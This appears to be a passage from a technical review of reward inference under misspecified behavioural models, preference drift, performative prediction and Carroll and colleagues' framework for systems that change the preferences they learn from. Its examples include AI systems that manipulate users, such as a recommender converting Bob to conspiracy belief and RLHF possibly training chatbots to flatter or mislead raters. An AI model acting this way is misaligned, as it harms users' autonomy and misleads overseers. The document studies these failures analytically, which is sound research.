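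The guarantee also weakens quickly if stronger preferences are possible. For gaps of up to 10 in either direction, c is about 0.000045, and the factor 2/c rises from 19 to about 44,000.

An analyst who doesn't know today's preference can't calculate D. If the comparisons are dated, the analyst could estimate D from the latest answers, but could also use those answers to estimate today's gap directly.

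### Experiments with biased demonstrators

Hong and colleagues tested their prediction in three small grid worlds. Reaching a goal earned a reward of 3, which had to be inferred, while stopping at a nearer waypoint earned 1 and falling into lava earned nothing. Moves went in an unintended direction 30% of the time. Some simulated people underestimated this risk and headed for the goal even when the waypoint was much safer. Others were short-sighted and settled for the waypoint too often. As these biases grew, the error in the inferred reward grew at most linearly with the divergence.

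The pattern was similar in Lunar Lander, a game in which a player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown was the pad's horizontal position. One group of simulated players misjudged how strongly the engines would accelerate the craft. Hong and colleagues stopped another group's training early to simulate players who were still learning the game.

These learners are less relevant to drift than they sound, because each one stayed at a fixed stage of learning while providing data, so the record didn't mix early and late behaviour. Giles and Chan's simulated demonstrators, by contrast, improved while providing data.

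Ten real people also played a version of Lunar Lander with simpler controls. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a single policy to imitate all ten players and used it as the true behaviour. The error in the inferred reward fell as they moved the assumed model step by step from near-perfect play towards this policy.

This is encouraging, but the test is easy. Blending in the true behaviour guarantees that the model improves in the right direction, which a researcher who has to guess people's biases can't count on. The program also had to infer only one number in every experiment, so the problems that Skalse and Abate describe had little chance to arise.

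### Comparing rewards by how they rank policies

Skalse and Abate object to measuring the error by the distance between two sets of numbers. Multiplying every reward by 100 creates a large distance but changes no decision. Gaps of +0.01 and −0.01 are very close but rank the options in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate instead use the STARC distance, which compares how two reward functions rank policies. It takes three steps to calculate:

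1. Remove everything from each reward function that can't affect the ranking. For a single choice, this means subtracting a constant so that the rewards sum to zero.
2. Divide each reward function by its length, the square root of the sum of its squared rewards, so that only its direction is left.
3. Take half the straight-line distance between the two results.

If the angle between the two directions is φ, the distance is sin(φ/2). It is 0 if the two reward functions rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. At a right angle it is 0.71. Skalse and Abate give about 0.5 for a right angle, but that is the distance at 60 degrees. The distance is also 0.5 if one reward function ranks some policies above others and the other ranks them all equally.

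With two options, the STARC distance depends only on the sign of each reward gap. In the running example, the fitted gap of +0.80 is at distance 0 from the gap of +2 that held for the first nine months, and at distance 1, the maximum, from today's gap of −2.

Skalse and Abate justify the STARC distance by its link to regret. Suppose a system switches policies because the estimated reward favours the change. The STARC distance bounds the worst possible loss of true reward from above and below, up to constant factors and as a share of the difference in true reward between the best and worst policies. A small distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss.

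### What a behavioural model can tolerate

For Skalse and Abate, a behavioural model is a rule f that turns any reward function R into behaviour. The person's behaviour really comes from another rule, g. With unlimited data, the program finds a reward function that would produce the observed behaviour under f. They call f ε-robust to g if it meets four conditions:

- Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the distance between R₁ and R₂ is at most ε. This limits the error when the model is wrong.
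- Whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), the distance is also at most ε. This limits the error when the model is right.
- f can reproduce every behaviour that g can produce.
- f and g are different rules.

They then prove that the Boltzmann-rational model f is ε-robust to g if and only if g(R) = f(t(R)) for some t that moves every reward function by a STARC distance of at most ε. The person therefore has to behave exactly as the model predicts for some reward close to their own. The maximum-entropy model of IRL has the same property.

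*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), a longer treatment, shows more clearly how far t can move a reward function. Apart from changes that don't affect the ranking, the limit is about 2ε times the reward function's length after the first step above, or about 20% of that length for ε = 0.1. The shorter paper's formula gives half as much because it leaves out the factor of one half in the STARC distance.

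If the inferred reward has to rank all policies correctly, the Boltzmann-rational model can be wrong only about the rationality coefficient β. If the reward only has to identify the best policy, the model also works for anyone who takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. A model that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour has to be exactly right in both cases.

A wrong β is harmless here because it changes only the scale of the inferred reward, not its direction. The true β can depend on the person's reward function, but it has to be the same for all the choices in the record, so the result doesn't cover a person who gradually becomes careless.

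For example, someone repeatedly picks one of three options, A, B and C, with constant rewards of 3, 1 and 0. In the first half of the period β is 1, and in the second half it is 0, so they pick at random. A program that assumes β = 1 throughout infers rewards of about 1.14, 0.18 and 0. The order of the options is right, but the STARC distance from the true reward is 0.09. The error can matter when a system chooses between policies that involve chance. Under the true reward, B is better than a 25% chance of A and a 75% chance of C, but the inferred reward ranks the gamble higher.

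### Small errors that can do great damage

Skalse and Abate next ask whether a model tolerates every rule close to it. It does only if very different rewards always produce noticeably different behaviour. Otherwise, a small change in behaviour could make one reward look like a very different one.

No continuous behavioural model meets this requirement when STARC distance measures the difference between rewards. A person with a gap of +0.01 picks A 50.25% of the time and a person with a gap of −0.01 picks it 49.75% of the time, but the distance between their rewards is 1. The distance stays at 1 however close the two gaps are to zero, so no level of accuracy in the model guarantees even a distance below 1.

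One could exclude such cases by assuming a minimum size for the part of the reward that affects decisions, which is the gap between A and B. A minimum length for the whole reward function isn't enough, because a person might give A a reward of 100.01 and B a reward of 100, a gap of only 0.01. If the true gap is at least 1, the person picks the better option at least 73% of the time. Their behaviour would then have to differ from the model's prediction by at least 23 percentage points before the ranking reversed. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that assumptions about the true reward could rule out their counterexample.

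Their results about discounting are harder to avoid. Most models of sequential decisions multiply a reward by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, for each step it lies in the future. Suppose a program assumes γ = 0.99, and we add 990 to the reward for entering a certain room and subtract 1,000 from the reward for leaving it one step later. Since 0.99 × 1,000 = 990, the two changes cancel out and the predicted behaviour stays the same. But if the person's discount factor is 0.98, the changes make entering the room more attractive by 10.

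The program can't tell these two reward functions apart, although they differ when we evaluate them with the person's own discount factor. Larger payments can make up for a smaller error in γ. Skalse and Abate prove that any error in γ, however small, rules out a guarantee of a STARC distance below 0.5, provided that the person's actions affect what happens next. A person who becomes more patient during the collection period has no single discount factor, so any fixed value is wrong for part of the record.

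A mistake about the effects of actions causes a similar problem. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery grid where an agent that tries to move right goes right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for each outcome, and another gives −1 for going straight and 2 for each diagonal. The average reward for trying to move right is 1 under both. If the grid isn't slippery, the same move gets a reward of 1 under the first function and −1 under the second.

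Neither problem arises when people compare two finished answers from a chatbot, because that choice involves no discounting and no uncertain movement. But a program can also be wrong about which options a person had. Skalse and Abate cite a 2020 paper by Freedman, Shah and Dragan, which found that this mistake can be catastrophic.

A wrong assumption about which options were available can look like drift. Suppose a person's gap stays at +2, but A is unavailable for the last quarter of the period, so the person has to pick B. If the program assumes that A was always available, it infers a gap of +0.67, close to the +0.80 of the running example. If A is unavailable for half the period, the inferred gap is −0.24 and the program ranks B first, although the person always preferred A.

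### Why the two theories reach different conclusions

The two sets of results don't contradict each other, because they measure different things under different assumptions.

| | Hong and colleagues | Skalse and Abate |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the reward | Squared distance between the parameters | STARC distance |
| Possible rewards | Those that a few parameters describe and the data identify uniquely | All reward functions, unless the analyst restricts them |
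| Behaviour | Strongly log-concave | Any continuous rule, for the result on small changes |
| Guarantee | On average, for the true reward | For every possible true reward |

Both theories apply to the same Bradley-Terry model. If we limit the gaps to a fixed range, strong log-concavity holds, so the KL divergence between two people's behaviour is at least c/2 times the squared difference between their gaps. Different gaps must therefore produce different behaviour. Skalse and Abate say this property is missing, which is true only if we measure the difference by STARC distance. Gaps of +0.01 and −0.01 give opposite rankings but almost the same behaviour, which is fine if only the size of the error matters, but not if the ranking does.

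The theories also treat a wrong discount factor differently. Hong and colleagues prove that the resulting divergence is at most

2 · k · R / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)) · |γ₁ − γ₂|,

where k is the number of actions, R is the largest reward, and γ₁ and γ₂ are the true and assumed discount factors. As γ₂ approaches γ₁, the bound approaches zero. The counterexamples of Skalse and Abate don't arise here because a program that infers only the reward for reaching a goal can't add large payments elsewhere.

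Even so, this bound can be very loose. With five actions, rewards of up to 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, it allows a divergence of 300/0.6, or 500. For comparison, the divergence from today's preference in the running example is 0.89. The grid-world experiments better support the claim that a small error in the discount factor does little harm in simple problems.

Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming that only one reward function fits the data best, which is false in most real problems, and for not showing when strong log-concavity holds. Both criticisms are fair, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They say they ignore the ambiguity about which reward function fits best to study the effect of a wrong model separately.

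However, a worst-case result shows little about how often the worst case occurs. The counterexample with discounting needs large positive and negative rewards that cancel out almost exactly, and few people have preferences like that. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the analysis to a set of likely reward functions. If the true reward is in that set with 95% probability, and the program picks from the set whenever one of its members fits the data, then a guarantee for the set holds with at least 95% probability. It is hard to choose a set that is small enough to exclude the counterexamples but still contains the true reward.

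### Does drift fit the definition?

The definition of ε-robustness treats a person's behaviour as a function of one reward function, but choices pooled over a period of drift also depend on what the person wanted earlier. Suppose two people both have a gap of −2 today and had a gap of +2 earlier in the period. If the first person held the old preference for a quarter of the period and the second held it for three quarters, the first picks A 31% of the time overall and the second picks A 69% of the time.

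The definition does apply if we fix the history of preferences. Suppose everyone starts with the opposite of their current preference and reverses it after a quarter of the period. The pooled choices then depend only on the current reward. For a single pair of options, the fitted reward gap is too small but always has the right sign, so the STARC distance is 0 and, by this strict standard, the Bradley-Terry model tolerates the drift perfectly. If the reversal comes after three quarters of the period, the fitted gap always has the wrong sign and the distance is 1.

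People's histories differ, so one reward could lead to several behaviours. For such cases, Skalse and Abate suggest requiring that the model tolerate every rule for choosing among those behaviours. The Bradley-Terry model does not meet this requirement if any history is possible. It does for a single pair and complete reversals if more than half of the data always comes from the current preference.

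With three or more options, the type of data matters too. Skalse and Abate point out that a Boltzmann-rational model can reproduce any policy that takes every action with some positive probability. If people choose from all the options at once, the program can match the pooled shares exactly by setting each option's reward to the logarithm of its share. With pairwise comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model generally can't match the pooled data exactly, because a mixture of Bradley-Terry models generally isn't a Bradley-Terry model. When it can't, it fails the third condition, and the definition doesn't classify it as robust for any ε, even if its estimate is good.

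The earlier example with two seasons shows the difference. The person's rewards for A, B and C are 4, 2 and 0 in spring, then 0, 1 and 2 in summer. With equal numbers of choices in both seasons, the two types of data give these results:

| Data | Inferred order | Fit to the pooled data | STARC distance from the summer reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices from all three options | A, C, B | Exact | 0.82 |
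| Comparisons of every pair | A, B, C | Not exact | 1 |

Both estimates put A first, although it is now the person's least favourite. The pairwise data contain a sign that no single reward produced them, but the menu data don't, because any three positive shares fit some reward perfectly. A good fit is therefore even less trustworthy with menu choices than with pairwise comparisons.

### How drift leads to the fragile region

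The most alarming result from Skalse and Abate concerns people who hardly care which option they get, so a mistake about their ranking does them little harm. But when preferences drift, people who care a great deal can produce the same nearly even choices, because opposite preferences from different times cancel out in the pooled data.

Suppose a person has a gap of +2 and then a gap of −2. If the first preference lasts for 51% of the period, they pick A 50.8% of the time overall, and the fitted gap is +0.03. If it lasts for 49%, they pick A 49.2% of the time, and the fitted gap is −0.03. Over a year, moving the change of mind by about a week is enough to reverse the fitted ranking. The two estimates have a STARC distance of 1, even though the two cases differ only in when the change happens.

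Sampling error makes this worse. With 1,000 comparisons, the fitted gap has the opposite sign from its limit nearly a third of the time. It takes about 16,600 comparisons to distinguish a share of 50.8% from 50% at the usual 95% level. Even with unlimited data, the fitted gap would converge to +0.03, which ranks A first although the person now prefers B.

Assuming that people have clear preferences doesn't help here, because the person in this example has a clear preference every day and their pooled choices still look like those of someone who doesn't care. The assumption would rule out Skalse and Abate's counterexample for someone with a constant reward, since that person would never choose almost evenly. The estimated gap of 0.03 also makes the wrong option look almost as good as the right one, but the person loses 2 units of reward each time the wrong one is chosen.

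The damage from the reversal depends on how the system uses the estimate. A system that always picks the option with the highest estimated reward would switch from always offering A to always offering B. A chatbot with the penalty used in RLHF would change less. In the earlier example with two equally likely answers and a penalty weight of 0.5, the chatbot gives answer A 51.5% of the time when the fitted gap is +0.03 and 48.5% of the time when it is −0.03. In both cases, it gives the person the answer they don't want about half the time.

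A part of the reward that stays constant also makes the estimate more stable. Suppose a person compares four answers, one for each combination of accurate or inaccurate and short or long. Accuracy is always worth 2 to them, while brevity is worth +2 in the first half of the period and −2 in the second. If all pairs are equally common, the effects of brevity cancel out and the fitted reward depends only on accuracy. Its STARC distance from today's reward is 0.38. Changing how the period is split between the two brevity preferences from 51/49 to 49/51 turns the direction of the fitted reward by only about two degrees, because the preference for accuracy keeps the fitted reward well away from zero.

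## When the system changes the preferences it learns from

The limits calculated so far assume that a person's choices don't depend on what the program has inferred. That assumption fails for a recommender or a chatbot, because its estimate determines what people see, and what people see can change what they like. When preferences are induced this way, the data depend on the estimate, so there may be several limits, each fitting the data it helps to produce.

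### Two estimates that both fit

Suppose a person's gap between A and B starts at +0.5. A system recommends whichever option its estimate ranks higher. Recommending an option shifts the gap by 1 in its favour for as long as the recommendation lasts. The person keeps comparing A and B, and the system regularly refits its estimate to the latest comparisons.

| Recommendation | Person's gap | Share of choices for A | Fitted gap | Next recommendation |
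|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | +0.5 | 62% | +0.5 | A |
| A | +1.5 | 82% | +1.5 | A |
| B | −0.5 | 38% | −0.5 | B |

The system keeps recommending whichever option it starts with, A or B, and in either case its estimate exactly matches the person's current preferences. In the running example, by contrast, the fitted gap of +0.80 never matched the person's preferences.

With unlimited data at the start, the system would choose A. With nine comparisons, there is a 22% chance that B wins most of them and the system starts with B. With 101 comparisons, the chance is below 1%. Later data can't correct the mistake of starting with B, because only the comparisons from before the first recommendation reflect the original gap. Two self-confirming estimates exist whenever the push from a recommendation is larger than the original gap.

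An analyst could detect the problem by recommending A and B at random for a while. The fitted gaps would be +1.5 after recommendations of A and −0.5 after recommendations of B, which average to the original +0.5.

Even then, the comparisons wouldn't show which recommendation is better for the person, because they reveal only the gap between the options within one state of mind, not how well off the person is in one state compared with another. Suppose A is worth 0.5 and B is worth 0 before any recommendation. If recommending an option adds 1 to its reward, the person gets 1.5 from A or 1 from B, so recommending A is better. If recommending B instead adds 2 to B's reward and 1 to A's, the person gets 2 from B, so recommending B is better. In both cases, A's reward minus B's is −0.5 after B is recommended, so the comparisons can't distinguish them.

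### When refitting converges

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. D(θ) is the distribution of data that results when a system uses a model with parameters θ. That model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower expected loss on D(θ). Refitting a stable model to data from D(θ) gives the same model again. In the table, +1.5 and −0.5 are both stable.

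Their main theorem gives a condition under which repeated refitting converges to a single stable point. It uses three numbers:

- ε limits how strongly the data respond to the model. If the parameters move by a distance d, the data distribution moves by at most ε·d.
- c is the minimum curvature of the loss as a function of the parameters.
- L limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the parameters or the data change.

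Refitting multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εL/c. If this ratio is below 1, repeated refitting converges to the same stable point from any starting point, and the distance to that point shrinks by at least that factor with every refit. Perdomo and colleagues also construct cases in which refitting never converges because one of the conditions fails.

The example fails the condition because the system responds only to the sign of its estimate. Changing the estimate from +0.01 to −0.01 swaps the recommendation and moves the person's gap by 2, as would any smaller change across zero, so no finite ε is large enough.

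A system whose recommendations change more gradually with the estimate can avoid the problem. Suppose it recommends A with probability σ(estimate/λ), as a chatbot would under the RLHF penalty with weight λ if the original model gave both answers equally often. Suppose also that the gap shifts in proportion to how much more often the system recommends one option than the other. With λ = 1, each refit at least halves the distance between any two estimates, so the gap converges to +0.94 from any starting estimate. With λ = 0.1, the system behaves almost like the earlier system, and the estimate can settle at either +1.50 or −0.48.

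### Why a stable point need not be best

A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model is tested on the data its own use would produce. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal models with a biased coin. Each toss has a feature X, equal to +1 or −1. The model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX, but the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, so the prediction influences the coin. The stable value of θ is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one is μ/(1 − 2ε).

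With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, the stable model predicts a 64% chance of heads when X is +1, and heads comes up 64% of the time. The optimal model predicts 75%, but heads comes up only 67.5% of the time. Its squared error is still slightly lower, 0.225 compared with 0.230, because its exaggerated prediction makes the coin more one-sided and so easier to predict.

A model of preferences can be optimal in this sense by making people more predictable. Neither stability nor optimality measures whether the person benefits. Stability can also be a very poor guide to predictive accuracy. Perdomo and colleagues bound the distance between stable and optimal models, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) points out that the bound can be too loose to be useful, and gives cases in which a stable point has the highest possible loss.

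### When no single estimate is stable

Some people tire of whatever a system recommends. Suppose the gap again starts at +0.5, but recommending an option now shifts it from that value by 1 against that option. Recommending A gives a gap of 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the next fit ranks B first. Recommending B gives 0.5 + 1 = +1.5, so the fit after that ranks A first. A system that refits to the latest data alternates between the two forever.

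A system that refits to all its past data behaves differently. It recommends whichever option has won more than half of all comparisons, and recommending an option makes it win less often. A's overall share of wins therefore approaches 50%, and the system recommends A about 72% of the time. The estimated gap approaches zero, which suggests the person is indifferent, but their actual gap is always −0.5 or +1.5.

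Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, prove a much more general result. They let a system choose at random among the models it has used so far. This mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data the mixture produces. After T rounds, the mixture falls short of stability by at most the learning algorithm's static regret in prediction loss, divided by T. So the mixture approaches stability for any algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than T, however people respond. The result covers the logistic loss used to fit a Bradley-Terry model. That loss lacks the curvature the 2020 theorem needs unless the analyst adds a penalty.

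Researchers have extended the theory to reinforcement learning. *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (2025) studies several learners whose policies can change the reward function, with AI assistants as an example. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the mixture-based approach to this kind of problem.

Farina and Perdomo argue that these results help explain why ordinary learning algorithms prevent runaway feedback. But a stable result can still be bad. In the first example, a system that always recommends B is stable, even though it got there through a sampling error.

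### Influence in proportion to the estimate

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, reaches a more hopeful conclusion by assuming a gentler kind of influence. The outcome is a stable part, which doesn't depend on the system, plus k times the system's current prediction. If the stable part of a gap is 0.5, refitting gives

new estimate = 0.5 + k × old estimate.

With k = 0.5 and a first estimate of 0, the next estimates are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, and they converge to 1.0. For any k between −1 and 1, the limit is the stable part divided by 1 − k, whatever the first estimate is. Positive influence therefore exaggerates the gap but keeps its sign, whereas a fluctuating preference shrinks it. The estimates have only one limit here because a small wrong estimate produces only a small push, whereas in the first example it produced a full push.

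If k is 1 or more, the estimates grow without limit. Hardt shows that a penalty on large predictions can prevent this. If the system minimises squared error plus δ times the squared prediction, each new estimate is divided by 1 + δ. With k = 3 and δ = 6, the estimate converges to 0.125, which is too small but has the right sign.

The ranking is less reliable when the system can influence preferences for some options more than others. Suppose the stable ratings of two films are 1.0 and 0.6. If k is 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second, the fitted ratings converge to 1.0 and 1.2, so the film that people originally liked less ranks first.

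Hardt also shows how to remove the system's influence from the estimate. In the sequence 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, the second change is half the first, so k is 0.5. Subtracting half of the old estimate from the new one then recovers the stable part, 0.5. This works only if the stable part doesn't change. A person whose gap drifted from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875 with no influence from the system would produce the same estimates. Hardt acknowledges that successive changes no longer identify k when the environment also drifts.

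### Feedback in language models

Engineers often repeat RLHF over several rounds, each with new comparisons of the latest model's answers. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) point out in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* that this is a form of performative prediction, because the reward model affects which answers the raters see next. They don't expect convergence to be guaranteed in general, since a small change in the reward model can produce a very different chatbot.

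In their experiments, the reward models nevertheless improved over four rounds, though most methods gained little after the third. Retraining on data from all the rounds worked much better than using only the latest data. However, a fixed seven-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the human raters, so the preferences stayed the same as the answers changed, and old labels never went out of date. The result doesn't show that keeping all the data is wise when the chatbot also changes what its raters want.

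Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, study a loop in which people do change, though their mathematical model covers beliefs about an unknown quantity rather than preferences. A chatbot learns from its users' beliefs and reports a summary, which the users treat as independent evidence. They therefore count their own opinions twice, and the chatbot then learns from their updated beliefs. Suppose the chatbot gives each user's view a weight a, and each user gives the chatbot's view a weight b, where 1 means as much trust as in one's own view. If the number of users times a times b is greater than 1, the group becomes confident of a false value. With 100 users, this happens if both weights are above 0.1, although people may trust a summary less when it comes from a larger group.

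Qiu and colleagues also looked for this loop in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT models. The diversity of concepts in users' messages fell suddenly after the release of some new versions and stayed lower, though it rose over time in other cases. The drops fit the hypothesis but are weak evidence of induced preferences, because a new version might also attract different users or encourage people to use the chatbot for different tasks. Either could change the messages without changing anyone's preferences.

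### Whose preferences a fixed reward stands for

Suppose an engineer knows exactly how a system will change people's preferences. The engineer still has to decide which preferences the system should serve. Carroll and colleagues formalise this choice with a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP. It has five parts:

- the possible states of the world;
- the person's possible cognitive states, which include anything that affects their judgments, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions;
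- the actions the system can take;
- the probability of each next state of the world and of the person, given the current ones and the system's action;
- a reward function for each cognitive state.

Each reward function assigns a reward to any action at any time, including times when the person has a different cognitive state. For example, Alice can judge today what her assistant should do next month, when she will want junk food.

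Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, who doesn't believe in conspiracy theories. At each step, a system can show him conspiracy content or do nothing. Showing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his original state. The original Bob gives each showing a reward of −100, including those that would happen while he is a believer. The converted Bob gives each showing +100. Suppose the system shows him conspiracy content ten times in a row.

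| Who judges each step | Total reward for ten showings |
|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start (initial reward) | −1,000 |
| Bob as he is at that step (real-time reward) | +800 |
| Bob as he is at the end (final reward) | +1,000 |

Carroll and colleagues match these standards to existing methods. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning usually count clicks as they happen, which is close to real-time reward. Learning a reward model once and then training a system on it for long interactions is close to initial reward. In standard RLHF, people judge finished answers, which resembles final reward and may train a chatbot to flatter or mislead its raters. An estimate fitted to an archive of changing preferences matches none of these standards. It weights the preferences people held at each time by how many labels they gave then, as in the Borda count results.

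Dynamic regret also uses real-time reward as its standard. Real-time reward favours converting Bob whenever the system plans more than two steps ahead, because the later rewards of 100 make up for the first loss. Under final reward, planning even one step ahead is enough to favour converting him, because Bob judges after his conversion, when he already approves.

Using the initial reward protects Bob's original preferences, but it can cause what Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the engineers learn his reward, the system keeps showing him conspiracy theories. If he later changes his mind, the system converts him back.

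Optimizing initial reward can also cause a person to lose the preferences it is meant to satisfy. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but won't pursue poetry without encouragement. If he becomes a poet, he will hate it. A system that follows his initial preferences encourages him to write poetry and keeps doing so after he becomes a poet, even though he now rates every step at −10.

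### Why retraining may not help

Retraining the reward model from time to time may not solve this because, as Carroll and colleagues note, a locked-in person may repeat the preference that keeps them there. Bob asks for more conspiracies if the engineers retrain after his conversion, and for none if they retrain before it. Both rewards are self-confirming, like the two estimates in the first example. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the broader point that a system's success at satisfying expressed preferences doesn't show whether it respects people's agency or shapes what they want.

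Retraining could cycle endlessly in Derek's case. Once he is a poet, the system maximizes the new reward by leaving him alone. He then stops writing and his ambition returns, so the system maximizes the next reward by encouraging him again. Like the person who tires of every recommendation, Derek has no stable preference for the system to learn.

### How far ahead the system plans

Carroll and colleagues prove that planning far enough ahead can make influence optimal under real-time reward. They assume that the person has two possible cognitive states, that the number of situations is finite, and that nothing is random. The system can move the person from the first cognitive state to the second but not back. Suppose that after the change, some policy earns a higher long-run average reward than any policy that never changes the person. Then every optimal policy changes the person when the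 planning horizon is long enough.

This happens because the loss from changing someone is limited, while the gain keeps accumulating. If the change loses 1,000 units of reward and then brings in 0.1 extra per step, the gain makes up for the loss after 10,000 steps. However strongly the person objects in their first cognitive state, the gain eventually exceeds the loss as long as the loss is finite.

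Shorter horizons don't reliably prevent influence either. Clickbait gets an immediate click but makes users trust a site less. A system that plans only one step ahead chooses clickbait, while one that plans further ahead may avoid it because of the later loss of trust. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

To defend real-time reward by arguing that the converted Bob is better off if the numbers are right, one must compare −100 from one Bob with +100 from the other. As the first example showed, comparisons between options don't determine the level of reward in each state of mind. Asking people for numbers would invite exaggeration, because the original Bob could prevent his conversion by reporting a large enough loss, and the converted Bob could respond by reporting a larger gain.

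### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table shows what each recommends for Bob, if he starts as a non-believer, and for Derek, if he starts with his ambition. In Bob's case, the system plans more than two steps ahead unless the objective is myopic.

| Objective | How it judges an action | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's preferences at each step | Convert | Leave alone |
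| Final reward | By their preferences at the end | Convert | Encourage until the last step |
| Initial reward | By their preferences at the start | Leave alone | Encourage |
| Natural shifts | By the preferences they would have had without the system | Leave alone | Encourage |
| Constrained real-time reward | By their current preferences, but preferences must develop as they would have without the system | Leave alone | Leave alone |
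| Myopic reward | By their current preferences, looking one step ahead | Leave alone | Encourage |
| Privileged reward | By one cognitive state that the designer selects | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | No reachable version of the person may be worse off than if the system did nothing | Leave alone | Leave alone |

Final reward leads to especially strange behaviour with Derek. The system encourages him until the last step and then stops, so that he is ambitious again when he judges the whole process.

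Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD lead the system to leave both men alone. But both objectives can also make it too cautious. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer that can nudge her to exercise. When she is tired, she doesn't want nudges, but once she has energy, she wants them even for times when she would be tired. Her reward values are the same as Bob's, so under both objectives the trainer doesn't nudge her.

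### Can any fixed reward be the right target?

Carroll and colleagues' results support an argument against using any fixed reward as the target, although they don't set it out in these steps:

1. A system's actions can affect which of several reward functions a person will have.
2. Those reward functions can disagree so much that no policy is best under all of them.
3. A fixed reward has to side with one of them, or weigh them against each other.
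4. The person's choices, and the way those choices respond to the system, don't determine which reward function should have authority.
5. So no fixed reward inferred from this information alone can be relied on as the right target.

The first two premises hold in some settings but not all. If every version of a person agrees on the best policy, their changing preferences create no conflict. The fourth premise is the most controversial. The examples of Bob and Diana support it, because many people would protect the original Bob but side with the energetic Diana, although the two cases are mathematically identical. A critic could reply that the mathematical description leaves out something important, such as whether the system deceives Bob. Carroll and colleagues accept that more information might separate the cases but doubt that engineers could collect all the relevant information.

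The conclusion is also limited. Carroll and colleagues prove that once someone has decided how to score a whole history of actions and preferences, an ordinary reward function with access to that history can express the decision. The hard part is deciding how to score the history.

One reply is to give priority to a considered preference, such as what the person would want if they were calm and well informed. This could explain why the original Bob and the energetic Diana have more authority than their other selves. But someone has to decide which state of mind counts as considered, and nobody can put a person into an ideal state to ask them. The person also may not keep the preference that gets priority. If the ambitious Derek has authority, the system still turns him into an unhappy poet.

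Another reply is to use the preferences the person would have had without the system. This gives the system no credit for making people easier to please, and it allows for ordinary changes of mind. But those preferences are hard to estimate once everyone uses the system, and Hardt's method of recovering them fails if they drift. They also aren't necessarily good. Someone might have stayed unhealthy or misinformed without the system, and a tutor or therapy chatbot is useful partly because it changes people. This standard also doesn't help Derek, whose natural preference is to be a poet.

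The most cautious approach, ParetoUD, accepts a policy only if its expected reward is at least as high as that of doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. Among these policies, it selects one that can't be improved under one reward function without doing worse under another. A tutor could then change a student's interests if the student would approve of the change both before and after it.

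However, any one version of a person can veto a policy, which is why the system never nudges Diana. Engineers would also need to know every reward function a person could reach. Carroll and colleagues suggest learning these from other people in the same cognitive state, but this works only if engineers can recognise such states. "Doing nothing" also has no clear meaning for a recommender that has to show something.

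ParetoUD can also be too permissive. In the first example, suppose every version of the person would rather have either option than no recommendation. Then always recommending A and always recommending B both satisfy ParetoUD. Neither policy is better for every version, because the person who has grown used to B prefers B. A system that settled on B after nine unlucky comparisons would therefore satisfy ParetoUD, even though the person originally preferred A.
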